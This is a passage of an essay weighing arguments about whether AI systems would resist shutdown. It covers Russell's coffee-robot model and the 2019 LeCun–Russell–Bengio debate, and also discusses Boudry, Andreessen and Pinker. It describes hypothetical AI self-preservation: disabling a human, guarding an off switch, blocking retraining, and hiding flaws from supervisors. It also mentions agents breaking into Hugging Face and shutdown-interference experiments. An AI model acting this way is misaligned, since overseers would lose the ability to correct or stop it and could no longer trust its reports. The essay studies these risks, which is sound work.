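The article's subtitle gives its central inference, that AI never needed to evolve, "so it didn't develop the survival instinct" that leads to dominating others. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about shutdown and open options with his colleagues, objected to this inference in a later review of the debate on his website, TurnTrout. Even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that systems that didn't evolve will lack one.

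Turner is right that the subtitle's reasoning is invalid, but he misnames the fallacy. He says the subtitle seems to affirm the consequent, which would mean observing a survival instinct in a robot and concluding that the robot evolved. The fallacy is denying the antecedent, since the premises are "if something evolved, it has a survival instinct" and "AI did not evolve", and the conclusion is "AI has no survival instinct".

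The same reasoning gives absurd results for other products of natural selection. LeCun and Zador list the ability to fly among the adaptations that resemble intelligence. Birds fly because of natural selection, but airplanes fly without having gone through it. Intelligence is an even harder case for them because LeCun has spent his career making machines intelligent. Animals have intelligence because it helped their ancestors survive, so their reasoning implies that machines cannot be intelligent.

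Perhaps LeCun and Zador are making the stronger argument that natural selection and deliberate design are the only known causes of self-preservation, so it is unreasonable to expect it in machines shaped by neither. This is a respectable argument, and it puts the burden of proof on the other side. But instrumental convergence is a proposal about another cause. The argument works only if that proposal fails, so skeptics have to explain what is wrong with it.

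How much the repaired argument proves also depends on what "survival instinct" means. LeCun and Zador are probably right that a machine won't acquire a drive to survive merely by becoming more capable. But they have given no reason to rule out a survival instinct in the broader sense of any tendency to prevent its own shutdown. A machine could have that tendency without a drive, just as the woman files her tax return without an instinct for filing. The article's conclusion about takeover depends on the broader meaning, but its evidence supports only the narrower one.

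Self-preserving behavior could also come from training data, a source that LeCun and Zador could more easily have overlooked in 2019. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people, who are products of evolution and often write about wanting to live. A model, which did not evolve, might therefore imitate self-preservation without having a drive or a plan.

### "Because it's not alive"

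Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the position more bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay on the firm's website that Shin (2023) in Fortune called a manifesto. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI has not evolved to struggle for survival, as animals have. AI does not want anything and "doesn't have goals", he writes, "because it's not alive", and it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

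Andreessen goes further than LeCun and Zador, who expect AI to pursue the goals that people give it. He denies that AI has goals at all, and the risk argument depends on its having them, because it holds that survival would help an AI achieve its goals. But his reason, that AI is not alive, has little bearing on whether it has goals in the sense that Bostrom and Omohundro use. A guided missile isn't alive either, yet it changes course when its target moves. Goals in their sense require behavior of this kind, along with some ability to plan. Machines may well have no goals if a goal has to be something that a living creature feels, but the risk argument doesn't depend on goals of that sort.

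Andreessen also misstates the view he rejects. He describes it as the idea that AI will "develop a mind of its own" and find motives for killing us, and he traces it to Prometheus, Frankenstein and the Terminator films. His discussion of killer AI omits the reasoning about instrumental goals, which had been in print for fifteen years. His answer is therefore a straw man, at least where he applies it to people who, as he notes, say they have studied the subject for decades.

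Andreessen then asks these opponents what would falsify their hypothesis. This is a good question, and Carlsmith would presumably agree. But Andreessen reports that they mostly answer "You can't prove it won't happen!" and then turns to their motives. He says that some want credit for dangerous work, that others earn a living by spreading alarm, and that "AI risk" has become a cult. Even if true, these claims would not affect whether his opponents' argument is sound.

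Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, offers a much better version of the idea that only living things can care about survival. A cell has to take in matter and energy to keep rebuilding itself, but it falls apart if it opens itself too far. Because its existence is always at risk, things can be good or bad for it. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, since producing a wrong word doesn't damage the model. Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI would care about surviving only if it had a body that was similarly precarious and had to maintain itself. Such a machine would put its own existence before our tasks. If a job might make it overheat, for example, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow.

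The essay in Quanta wrongly concludes that self-preservation "can't be a subgoal" and has to be the core goal. Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care about existing for its own sake. But when the magazine asked Hinton whether a chatbot has a survival instinct, he made a claim about planning: an agent that can form subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. To refute this, Di Paolo would have to show that a system with nothing at stake cannot identify and avoid obstacles to a task. Ordinary chess programs already identify and avoid obstacles within the game. Hinton's answer was also considerably better than his lecture, where he moved from subgoals to what a machine really wants.

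### Boudry's two kinds of goal

The philosopher Maarten Boudry comes closer to the real argument than LeCun, Zador or Andreessen. He first approached the subject through evolution, in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition between companies already subjects AI to natural selection and will make it selfish. If true, this would undermine LeCun and Zador's third step. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that the process looks more like dog breeding. Some variants leave more descendants than others, but people decide which ones and can choose docile ones. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become ruthless if they copied themselves and competed without human control. They leave instrumental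 convergence outside the paper's scope.

Boudry later took up the argument in an essay for the website Human Progress. He states it well and notes that it requires no malice, emotion or lust for power. His one serious mistake is to say that proponents regard self-preservation as "an inevitable consequence of intelligence crossing some threshold". Bostrom allowed exceptions, and the earlier paper had quoted Omohundro's qualification, "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

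In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that "goal" has two meanings. An evolved creature has non-negotiable drives that persist in every situation and are tied to a sense of self and a deep urge to stay alive. A program has a narrow target that applies only in a certain context. A chess engine "wants" to checkmate its opponent, but only within the game, and it will not resist being switched off one move before it wins. Boudry thinks people who expect AI to guard its existence mistake the second kind of goal for the first.

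Boudry accepts more of the argument than he seems to. He says that intelligence is "orthogonal to goals and preferences", and he writes in the Human Progress essay that overarching goals like those of evolved agents create strong incentives, "through instrumental convergence", to survive and gather resources. But he denies that AI systems will have such goals unless people breed them under blind selection or deliberately build them that way. In Carlsmith's terms, this is mainly a dispute about Alignment Difficulty, because Boudry thinks developers can fairly easily build useful systems whose goals stay conditional.

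His examples don't settle that question. A chess engine has no information about the computer it runs on or the computer's off switch, and it couldn't do anything about the switch if it had. It therefore fails two of the three conditions for instrumental self-preservation, whether or not its goal is narrow. A system that understands its situation and can act on it is a more interesting case. Boudry offers one in a reply to a reader of the Human Progress newsletter. He describes an intelligent drone with orders to find its target and blow itself up, and asks where its instinct for self-preservation is. It has none, but a capable drone would still avoid being shot down on the way, because it can't destroy the target if it has already crashed. The example illustrates instrumental convergence well, since the drone would protect itself only as far as its mission required.

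Drexler, whom Boudry quotes in support, makes a stronger point because it concerns how developers build AI. A modern "system" may consist of dozens of models that each perform a brief task and then stop running, with no lasting entity that could have an interest in surviving. This makes a single scheming machine less likely. But a goal can outlast the individual models working on it, as a company's goal can outlast its staff, so such a collection could still have reason to keep the project running.

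Boudry's main proposal is that developers give a system the goal of pursuing its task only while it is running, and always subject to further instructions. They could also tell it that any resistance to shutdown "will set your reward function to zero". Suppose a finished job earns the system 10 points and a job that people stop halfway earns 4. If the system is ordered to stop, it does better to obey, because resisting would earn it 0. But if it detects a flaw in its work that would lead its supervisors to stop it, reporting the flaw earns 4 and hiding it earns 10. Boudry could extend the penalty to concealment, but someone would have to discover the concealment to apply it.

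This calculation also assumes that the system is trying to earn points. Turner has since added a warning to his TurnTrout review that reward functions do not simply specify goals. Rewards adjust a system during training, but they do not by themselves determine what it comes to pursue. The warning limits what we can conclude about trained systems from Turner's theorem, and it applies equally to a rule against resistance that exists only in the reward.

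Conditional goals could still be possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a robot that has good reason to leave its off switch alone, which supports Boudry better than his chess engine does. But he mostly writes about what developers should do. He says that goals "should always be conditional" and that it would be foolish to design an AI that resists its maker. Proponents agree with both statements but doubt that developers know how to reliably train AI to have such goals, and Boudry offers little evidence that developers do.

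The same gap appears in his treatment of deception. Boudry and Friederich suggest that the scenario in which an AI hides its selfish motives from its trainers is close to circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish. But as Carlsmith's banana-seeking agents show, an AI has a reason to hide its motives if its goal differs from its trainers' goal, even if its goal has nothing to do with the AI itself.

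Boudry does better than most on the fourth question because he answers his critics and sometimes concedes points. When readers of the Human Progress newsletter cited experiments in which models had interfered with a shutdown, he replied that the behavior was role-play because it was so sensitive to wording. One reader pointed out that the behavior still contradicted his claim that today's models are "completely indifferent" to shutdown, and Boudry granted that the behavior was worrying.

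The question came up again after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Boudry wrote that the agent responsible did not care about its existence "independent of the assigned task", and that there was no evidence it had resisted once the security team intervened. His point about resistance is relevant evidence, though from a single incident. But an agent that cares about its existence only for the sake of a task is no objection to instrumental convergence, which concerns exactly such agents. In the same reply, he accepted that models might imitate human self-preservation so well that their behavior would be indistinguishable from the real thing, and he supported hard limits on agents that work for long periods without proper guardrails.

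He has also conceded that an AI able to take over the world would have to plan far ahead and keep stable aims across situations, and that such a system would have genuine goals. He denies that greater intelligence, or even a longer planning horizon, would automatically produce such a system. Yet he and Friederich report that developers are widely expected to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. They accept that these systems would be agents in a sense much closer to the human one. His case for calm therefore depends on developers keeping these systems' goals narrow and open to correction while making the systems more like agents.

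## The 2019 Facebook exchange on self-preservation

LeCun took much the same position as Boudry, but earlier and in response to direct questions. He had posted a link to the Scientific American article on Facebook, and the comments became an argument about whether a machine would protect itself. TurnTrout dates the argument to September 26, 2019. Zador took part, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Ben Pace then copied the thread to LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

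The dispute began several years before the 2019 exchange. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues mentioned the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to, and cited an interview with "Facebook's artificial intelligence expert", evidently LeCun. LeCun had also told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. Russell attacked this view in Vanity Fair in 2017, saying that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, and that if you threaten a robot on its way to get coffee, "it's going to kill you". Both of Russell's claims are stronger than the instrumental convergence argument supports. Bostrom had allowed for exceptions, and Russell's own 2016 paper described a robot with a goal and a good reason to leave its off switch alone.

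### The coffee robot

A commenter named Elliot Olds began by telling LeCun that the article had left out the argument that power and survival are instrumental goals for "almost any ultimate goal". He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown "unless we do something special to counteract this", and added that he had never seen LeCun address this point directly. Olds summarized the argument fairly, including its qualification, so LeCun had now seen the actual argument.

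Russell followed with a toy MDP in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot "will necessarily press that button" as part of the optimal solution.

Suppose that coffee is worth 1, no coffee is worth 0, and there is a 0.01 chance that the human switches the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves her alone, its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it presses the button, it is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is therefore the better choice, even though the model includes no fear, hatred or ambition.

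Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the general form. If the robot's action is worth a positive amount U, and the human lets it go ahead with probability p, then leaving her alone is worth pU and disabling her is worth U. The robot does better by disabling her whenever p is less than 1. But they get this result by assuming that the human, like any other hazard in the environment, might stop the robot for reasons unrelated to whether its action is good. The coffee model makes the same assumption.

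Russell said his point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation". The observation is correct, though even within the model "necessarily" holds only if pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If pressing it reduced the reward by 0.02, say because the coffee cooled, pressing would be worth 0.98 and the robot would do better to leave the human alone. The model also omits nearly everything a designer might add, and LeCun and Zador directed their objections at those omissions.

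### LeCun's five replies

When Bengio asked LeCun what he made of Russell's point, LeCun said that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well and gave five reasons for not worrying about it.

1. After the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off.
2. A designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives with no safeguard terms.
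3. A designer would have to be "rather incompetent" to provide no way of adding terms later, when unforeseen bad behavior appears. Education and laws do this for people.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack it physically. A virus is far less intelligent than you are, but it can still kill you.
5. A second machine built only to neutralize the first would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

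The table sets these against the premises of the risk argument, using Thorstad's labels.

| Reply | Premise it denies | Does it deny the coffee robot's incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Goal Realization, for a goal already reached | Only after delivery |
| Safeguard terms | Alignment Difficulty | No, it says designers would outweigh the incentive |
| Terms added later | Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment | No |
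| Physical attack | Disempowerment | No |
| A guard machine | Disempowerment | No |

Most of the replies therefore accept that a machine built as Russell described would have a reason to protect itself. LeCun more or less said so, but he thought the argument relevant only in "a fantasy world" whose engineers could design superintelligent machines but were foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". The article had offered a different reason not to worry, that machines lack a survival instinct because they never evolved. His position in the thread is better because it addresses his opponents' argument, but it requires evidence that safeguards are easy, which facts about orangutans don't provide.

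Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, noticed that all five replies resemble existing research in his field. Researchers were already studying AI limited to bounded tasks, AI that follows norms, corrigibility (making a system accept correction), physical confinement, and the use of some AI systems to keep others safe. Byrnes found LeCun's ideas reasonable on their face, but thought each was much harder than it looks or less likely to work. He also regretted that LeCun was discouraging people from working on them.

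LeCun deserves some credit for listing off the cuff much of what specialists considered worth trying. The specialists' belief that the problems are hard is only weak evidence that they are, since people who think a problem is easy seldom choose it as a career. The details of the problems are better evidence of their difficulty.

### Adding the objections to the model

Most of LeCun and Zador's proposals can be added to Russell's model as numbers. Let q be the chance that the human switches the robot off, c the penalty for harming her, and r the chance that other people retaliate and stop the robot before it delivers the coffee. Leaving her alone is worth 1 − q, and disabling her is worth 1 − r − c. The robot has a reason to disable her only if r + c is less than q.

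| Change to the model | Leave her alone | Disable her | When the incentive disappears | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1 | It doesn't | – |
| Penalty of 0.05 for harm | 0.99 | 0.95 | Penalty above 0.01 | A penalty that covers every way of stopping her |
| Retaliation risk of 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Risk above 0.01 | People who notice and win in time |
| She reaches for the switch only after delivery | 1 | 1 | At once, leaving a tie | A robot with nothing to gain by checking its work |

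LeCun is right that a small penalty is enough here, but it has to grow with the value of the task and the chance of shutdown. If the human sees something going badly wrong and is 90% likely to reach for the switch, the penalty must exceed 0.9. If the task is worth 1,000 instead of 1, the penalty must exceed 10 even when the chance of shutdown is only 1%. A designer could set it at a million to be safe. But if the same penalty covers accidents, and an ordinary trip from the kitchen carries a one in 100,000 chance of scalding somebody, the expected penalty is 10 for a coffee worth 1, and the robot will never make the trip.

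Deciding what the penalty covers is harder than deciding its size. A robot that loses points for hurting the human can still lock her out of the kitchen or jam the switch, and either way it still earns 1 point. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, illustrates the difficulty with the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. The broom scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Mickey's own scoring would also include −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death, and many other terms he never thought to write down. LeCun's safeguards are the missing terms, and the designer has to think of them before the machine does something they would have penalized.

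Zador suggested retaliation, and LeCun suggested physical attack and a guard machine. All three work by making a robot that turns on people more likely to fail. This deterrence is weakest when people need it most. Suppose they have realized that the robot is dangerous and are 99% likely to switch it off. Waiting is then worth 0.01 to the robot, while a desperate attack with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1. Deterrence also rewards any robot that can act unnoticed.

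LeCun assumes that the guard machine and the first machine have similar computing resources, but the first machine would have reason to acquire more. Stopping an opponent that might try hacking, bribery or persuasion also isn't obviously a specialized task, so the guard might have to be a general system too, with its own alignment problem. MIRI advises against running code that would try to resist shutdown, even if you are convinced the attempt would fail.

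LeCun's point about finished tasks is correct in Russell's model, where the robot knows for certain that it has delivered the coffee and the reward stops there. Real robots are never completely certain. If a robot is 99.9% confident that the coffee is on the right desk, and could raise this to 99.95% by staying on to check, it has a slight incentive to avoid shutdown. MIRI uses this reasoning to explain why a broom with one cauldron to fill might keep fetching water, in case the cauldron leaks. Maximizing the chance of success makes a modest goal open-ended. A designer could fix the reward at the moment of delivery, or add a small penalty for resisting shutdown, and either would work for coffee. But much of what people want from advanced AI, such as running an electrical grid, has no moment of delivery, so the incentive to avoid shutdown would last as long as the task does.

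### Changing the robot's mind

LeCun's main point, which he repeated several times, was that engineers can change a machine's objective later. He argued that being able to modify it directly would make machines much easier to control than people, whom laws and schooling can only influence from outside.

Yet the coffee calculation stays the same if the human, with probability 0.01, retrains the robot to fetch tea rather than switching it off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has an expected payoff of 0.99 if it allows the retraining and 1 if it prevents it. Bostrom gave this reason in 2012 for expecting agents to protect their goals from alteration. Like an off switch, a mechanism for adding new terms to a machine's objective is useful only if the machine lets people use it. Nobody in the thread said this explicitly, though Bengio came closest when he wrote that a sufficiently intelligent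 system might "foil our attempts at setting objective functions". LeCun replied that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, which leaves open who would set those systems' objectives.

A designer could also reward the robot for accepting shutdown. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee if nobody uses the off switch, and 1 for shutting down if somebody does. Its expected reward is then 1 whether or not it interferes with the human, so it no longer has an incentive to interfere. But if the coffee machine is unreliable and the robot succeeds only 90% of the time, its expected reward is 1 for shutting down and 0.9 for fetching coffee. The robot then has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening somebody into using the switch. Lowering the shutdown reward to exactly 0.9 removes that reason too.

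MIRI had studied this kind of balancing and found that it fails in another way. The robot behaves as though nobody will ever use the switch. It won't tamper with the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. For example, it would approve a software update that deletes the switch as dead code. MIRI wanted a system that people could switch off, that would not try to influence whether they did, and that would protect their ability to do so. In 2017, MIRI reported that it had found no way to get all three properties at once.

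This counts heavily against LeCun's claim that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the behavior, at least for machines that maximize a score, but it does not show that the problem is insoluble. Russell's solution, which Bengio praised in the thread, is a machine that is unsure of its objective and can therefore learn from being corrected. LeCun also wanted objectives that people could change, but only Russell's proposal gives the machine a reason to accept the change.

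### Zador and the killing of humanity

Zador disputed that switching off the human would be the optimal policy. He argued that a robot that was not omnipotent would risk retaliation if it killed people, while an omnipotent one would have endless alternatives, such as "an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch". He concluded that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are "close to a set of measure 0", meaning that a scenario picked at random would almost never be one of them.

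Zador exaggerated Russell's claim before answering it. Russell's robot disables one person who might interrupt it, and Russell had said nothing about killing all humans. Zador's force field also supports Russell's argument, which predicts that a robot will put its off switch out of reach. Russell pointed this out, adding that it was "one of the things we are trying to avoid".

Zador could be right about killing but wrong about self-preservation. Turner's later theorem concerns all the ways to avoid shutdown, taken together. If one of the 999 alternatives to shutdown in the earlier example involves killing everybody, then killing everybody is best only one time in a thousand, but avoiding shutdown in some way is still best 999 times in a thousand. Adding more alternatives, as Zador does, makes both killing everybody and shutting down less likely to be the best option.

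His point has more force against the claims higher up Thorstad's ladder. Anyone who argues that AI would cause a catastrophe needs a reason to think that a machine's preferred way of staying on would be terrible for humanity, and the coffee model provides none. A robot that sits behind a force field until it has delivered a cup of coffee would only be a nuisance. If a machine that ran the power supply permanently shielded itself in this way, people would have lost control of something they depend on, but Russell did not make that argument in the thread.

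Zador then offered an analogy. If the problem is to find two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 will do, but they are hardly a natural choice. But every such pair solves Zador's problem equally well, whereas an MDP ranks its solutions. In Russell's model, a solution that scores 1 beats one that scores 0.99, however unnatural the better one looks. Zador's point was that a richer and more realistic model would contain better options than hurting people. That is plausible, but it's an empirical claim about what those options are and how a machine would rank them.

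### Why would anyone build it?

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will cause deaths. He granted that this was true but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, made much the same point more politely, writing that it would be odd to build a robot that could kill people without also giving it priorities that put a human life above a coffee.

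A car has no objective that braking would interfere with, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty. Rossi was more careful, calling value alignment "still a research challenge", though she was more optimistic than Russell and hoped that combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning would help. Richard Mallah, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replied that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

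Russell replied to Rossi that people build misaligned machines "all the time". He said the standard model of AI, as he called it, assumes a fixed, known objective, and he gave examples of the harm this had done. Social media companies had maximized clicks. Google had trained photo software to minimize its total number of errors, as if all errors were equally bad, and the software had put a grossly insulting label on pictures of Black people. These engineers were not unbelievably stupid, but they had left something out of the objective.

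*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay posted on LessWrong a month later, makes a stronger case for LeCun's position than he did. It contrasts two robots. One is like a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, whose programmers have settled everything in advance. The other can carry out requests that nobody trained it for. To fetch coffee, it must work out that the coffee should be liquid, that the route should not go through Timbuktu, and that downloading a picture of a cup doesn't count. The essay argues that it would be strange for a system to get all this right from general understanding and then conclude that killing somebody on the way is fine. It suggests that general intelligence may be hard to build without some safeguards emerging along with it.

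The essay also points out that a robot of this kind has to infer what a request means, so it would naturally be somewhat uncertain about its objective, as Russell recommends. Unlike LeCun's question about stupidity, this is a real argument about Alignment Difficulty. A commenter on the essay identified its weak point, which is that the danger shifts from the specific goal of fetching coffee to the general goal of satisfying requests. If training has given the robot a distorted version of that general goal, it might fetch coffee impeccably while arranging for a supply of people whose requests are very easy to satisfy. Its understanding of coffee doesn't show what goal it uses its knowledge to pursue.

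### Facebook's own objective

To show that people can correct an objective, LeCun cited Facebook, his employer. He wrote that it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, and had taken steps against clickbait.

Russell replied that this "makes my point for me", because Facebook had stopped on account of the objective being wrong. He argued that the platform was not especially intelligent but was extremely powerful, since billions of users spent hours a day on it, and that its engineers had still given it a bad goal.

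Russell's Facebook example did not quite prove what he said it did. He described LeCun as saying that only stupid people would put the wrong objective into a very powerful machine. LeCun's claim was about giving a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives with no safeguards. Facebook's system was not superintelligent, and according to LeCun, its operators could correct it and did.

Still, Russell had the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether competent people make this kind of mistake. A large company with many able engineers had optimized a bad measure on a system that affected a large share of humanity. LeCun called the story "unremarkable" because people correct bad side effects when they emerge. He may well have been right about that too, but if such mistakes are unremarkable, people don't have to be ridiculously stupid to make them.

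The case provides little evidence about self-preservation, because Facebook's ranking software could not detect or prevent the engineers' change to its objective. It shows that objectives can go wrong and that people can fix them in a system that doesn't resist, but the dispute was about systems that might resist.

Russell's other example bears more directly on resistance. LeCun had written that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He described fossil fuel companies as maximizers of a fixed objective, profit, that foresaw global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully against measures that would have restrained them. Such a company is something like an agent that protects its objective from correction, though it consists of people with their own motives. The example still refutes LeCun's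 claim about design, and LeCun never answered it.

### What LeCun conceded

In his last comment in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun listed the points he thought both sides accepted. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, and people must update them whenever bad effects emerge. There should also be an easy way to train the finer points of an objective through simple interaction, much as we educate children. He thought the two sides disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing systems that had "badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives" and were powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence.

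LeCun began by talking about "moronic objectives" and saying that only fools would get the objective wrong. By the end, he was saying that everybody will get it wrong to some extent and must be able to fix it. Zador had moved too, agreeing with Bengio that value alignment was important and "not a solved problem". The remaining disagreement was reasonable, and LeCun stated it well except for the word "somehow", which treated how an objective could become unmodifiable as a mystery. Instrumental convergence is a proposed explanation of how that could happen.

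Bengio had earlier tried to quantify the difference, suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem while Russell was not. Neither side adopted the figure, and it probably understates their disagreement. Russell thought there was "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and installing it, which suggests he was worried about much more than a remaining 0.1% risk.

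Bengio also wrote the last comment in the exchange, arguing that as agents become more intelligent, they find it easier to exploit the gap between the objective we gave them and what we wanted, and their mistakes do more harm. There may then be little time to react. This is the right challenge to a policy of correcting problems as they appear, because that policy works only if we can survive the early mistakes. The two men went on arguing for years. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio recalls many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun", and says they still have very different views on some of these issues.

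### How well the two sides argued

Russell won the argument about his model but sometimes wrote as if nothing else were in dispute. He declared that his point "cannot be addressed", which discouraged discussion of it. When Zador questioned the optimal policy, Russell sarcastically thanked him for showing that 2 + 2 is not 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. The joke was accurate about the model, but Zador was asking whether the model resembled the world. *Fetch The Coffee!* explains why the model was persuasive. The button labels "fetch the coffee" and "switch off the human" lead readers to imagine a general-purpose robot that understands both phrases, when the mathematics describes something closer to a vacuum cleaner. A commenter on the essay advises people who hold Russell's views not to call their opponents stupid.

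Russell's worst answer was the one on defensive robots. He called the idea "terrifying" and said that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio had to supply the argument that armed guard robots might be misaligned too. LeCun replied to Bengio that the guards would be like police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people. That describes what the guards are supposed to do, so it doesn't address the worry that they might do something else.

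LeCun was no more polite, and he too attacked a position that nobody held. After Russell had said twice that emotions had nothing to do with the argument, LeCun dismissed the claim "that emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior". He also left a technical objection from Bengio unanswered. LeCun had suggested using one AI system to judge another, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce fake examples and another learns to spot them. Bengio, who knew the method as well as LeCun did, replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a system optimized against a fixed judge settles on a narrow range of outputs that the judge rates highly. His reply directly challenged the idea that AI could supply the objectives.

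LeCun's remark that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives" deserved more attention than it got. If they weren't, he argued, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. This is the one place in the thread where he challenges Goal Pursuit in general. In the coffee model, the strength of the incentive is q, so a subgoal can be weak or strong depending on the circumstances. It is tiny when shutdown is unlikely and nearly as strong as the goal of getting coffee when shutdown is almost certain. LeCun himself relied on strong subgoals when he explained that laws make people adopt the subgoal "don't steal" to avoid punishment. Turner later acknowledged a good related point, that orangutans suggest an intelligent creature need not seek power, and designers will be trying to build one that doesn't.

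Russell never answered LeCun's best comment about real systems, which was that engineers train AI systems in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective". A robot trained with coffee rewards might therefore not be calculating how to get more of them, in which case the MDP describes its training and not its motives. LeCun added that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, and that until somebody did, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". That was fair in 2019, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face have since made it out of date. Russell did answer this point about timing, saying that we don't need to know how a future system will reach its objectives to see that a fixed objective would be a problem.

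Press coverage simplified the exchange. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) printed Russell's coffee robot example and the five replies, but left out LeCun's closing list. It also equated the robot with a machine that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. Readers who didn't follow its link to the transcript would have seen the two sides where they disagreed most.

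Turner was still working on his theorem when the thread appeared, and wished he had finished the theorem by then. In his review on TurnTrout, he calls the debate "really, really confused" and says that it "suffers for lack of formal grounding". He thinks the participants should have specified an environment and their beliefs about the machine's possible objectives, and then debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine learns to seek it. He doubts that anyone significantly changed their mind.

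Turner's complaint fits Russell and Zador well, but LeCun less so. Russell had a formal model of one robot and drew conclusions about machines in general, while Zador talked about measure zero without saying what he was measuring. LeCun was claiming that engineers would choose objectives with care and repair them when they failed, and no theorem about most possible objectives can establish whether they will. Turner considers LeCun's underlying question a good one: if we choose the objective, why must it reward seeking power?

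## Steven Pinker's answers and his debate with Stuart Russell

Pinker, who teaches psychology at Harvard, argued against AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and again in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 AI collection *Possible Minds*. In the essay, he separates two fears. One is that a superintelligent machine would want to dominate us. The other is that it would harm us by accident, by interpreting a goal we gave it too literally and ignoring everything else we care about.

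His answer to the first fear is close to the one LeCun and Zador gave later that year. He argues that people who expect a clever machine to enslave us confuse intelligence with motivation, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his account, human reasoning comes with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources" because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A machine with a different history need not have those goals.

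This restates the orthogonality thesis, and it is a sound answer to anyone who thinks intelligence brings ambition. But Pinker treats the desire for resources as a product of evolution. Omohundro had argued eleven years earlier that a machine would seek resources as a means to its goals, whatever those goals were, and Pinker's essay omits that argument.

Pinker adds that a power-hungry machine would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, since it would need people to build its processors and connect it to the world. This argument was reasonable in 2019, but people have since given AI agents access to the internet and to their own computers because connected agents are more useful. A machine might therefore not have to extract much of this cooperation.

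### Why Pinker calls the second fear self-refuting

The second fear comes with stock examples. A machine with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town. A machine that makes paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips, including us. A machine that maximizes happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because he thinks they depend on two absurd combinations:

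1. Humans are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet "so idiotic" that they hand it control of the universe without testing it.
2. The AI is brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet "so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

The first combination is not contradictory, since engineers can be brilliant at making something work and careless about what it is for. Developers also train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, so they can produce an ability without understanding it. Nor does the risk argument require anyone to skip the tests, because in its strongest form a dangerous system passes them.

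The second combination would be absurd if the danger came from misunderstanding, but Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand very well what people mean and doubts only that they will care. A con man, for example, gets more money the better he understands his victim's intentions.

Pinker has a deeper reason for expecting a clever machine to be considerate. He writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is "not an add-on to intelligence" but intelligence itself, and that the same is true of interpreting what a speaker intends. This is partly right, because an agent that has several goals and can't trade them off will do badly at all of them. But skill at weighing goals doesn't determine which goals an agent has. A chess program is superhumanly good at weighing its king's safety against the capture of a pawn, yet it gives no weight to whether its opponent is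 enjoying the game.

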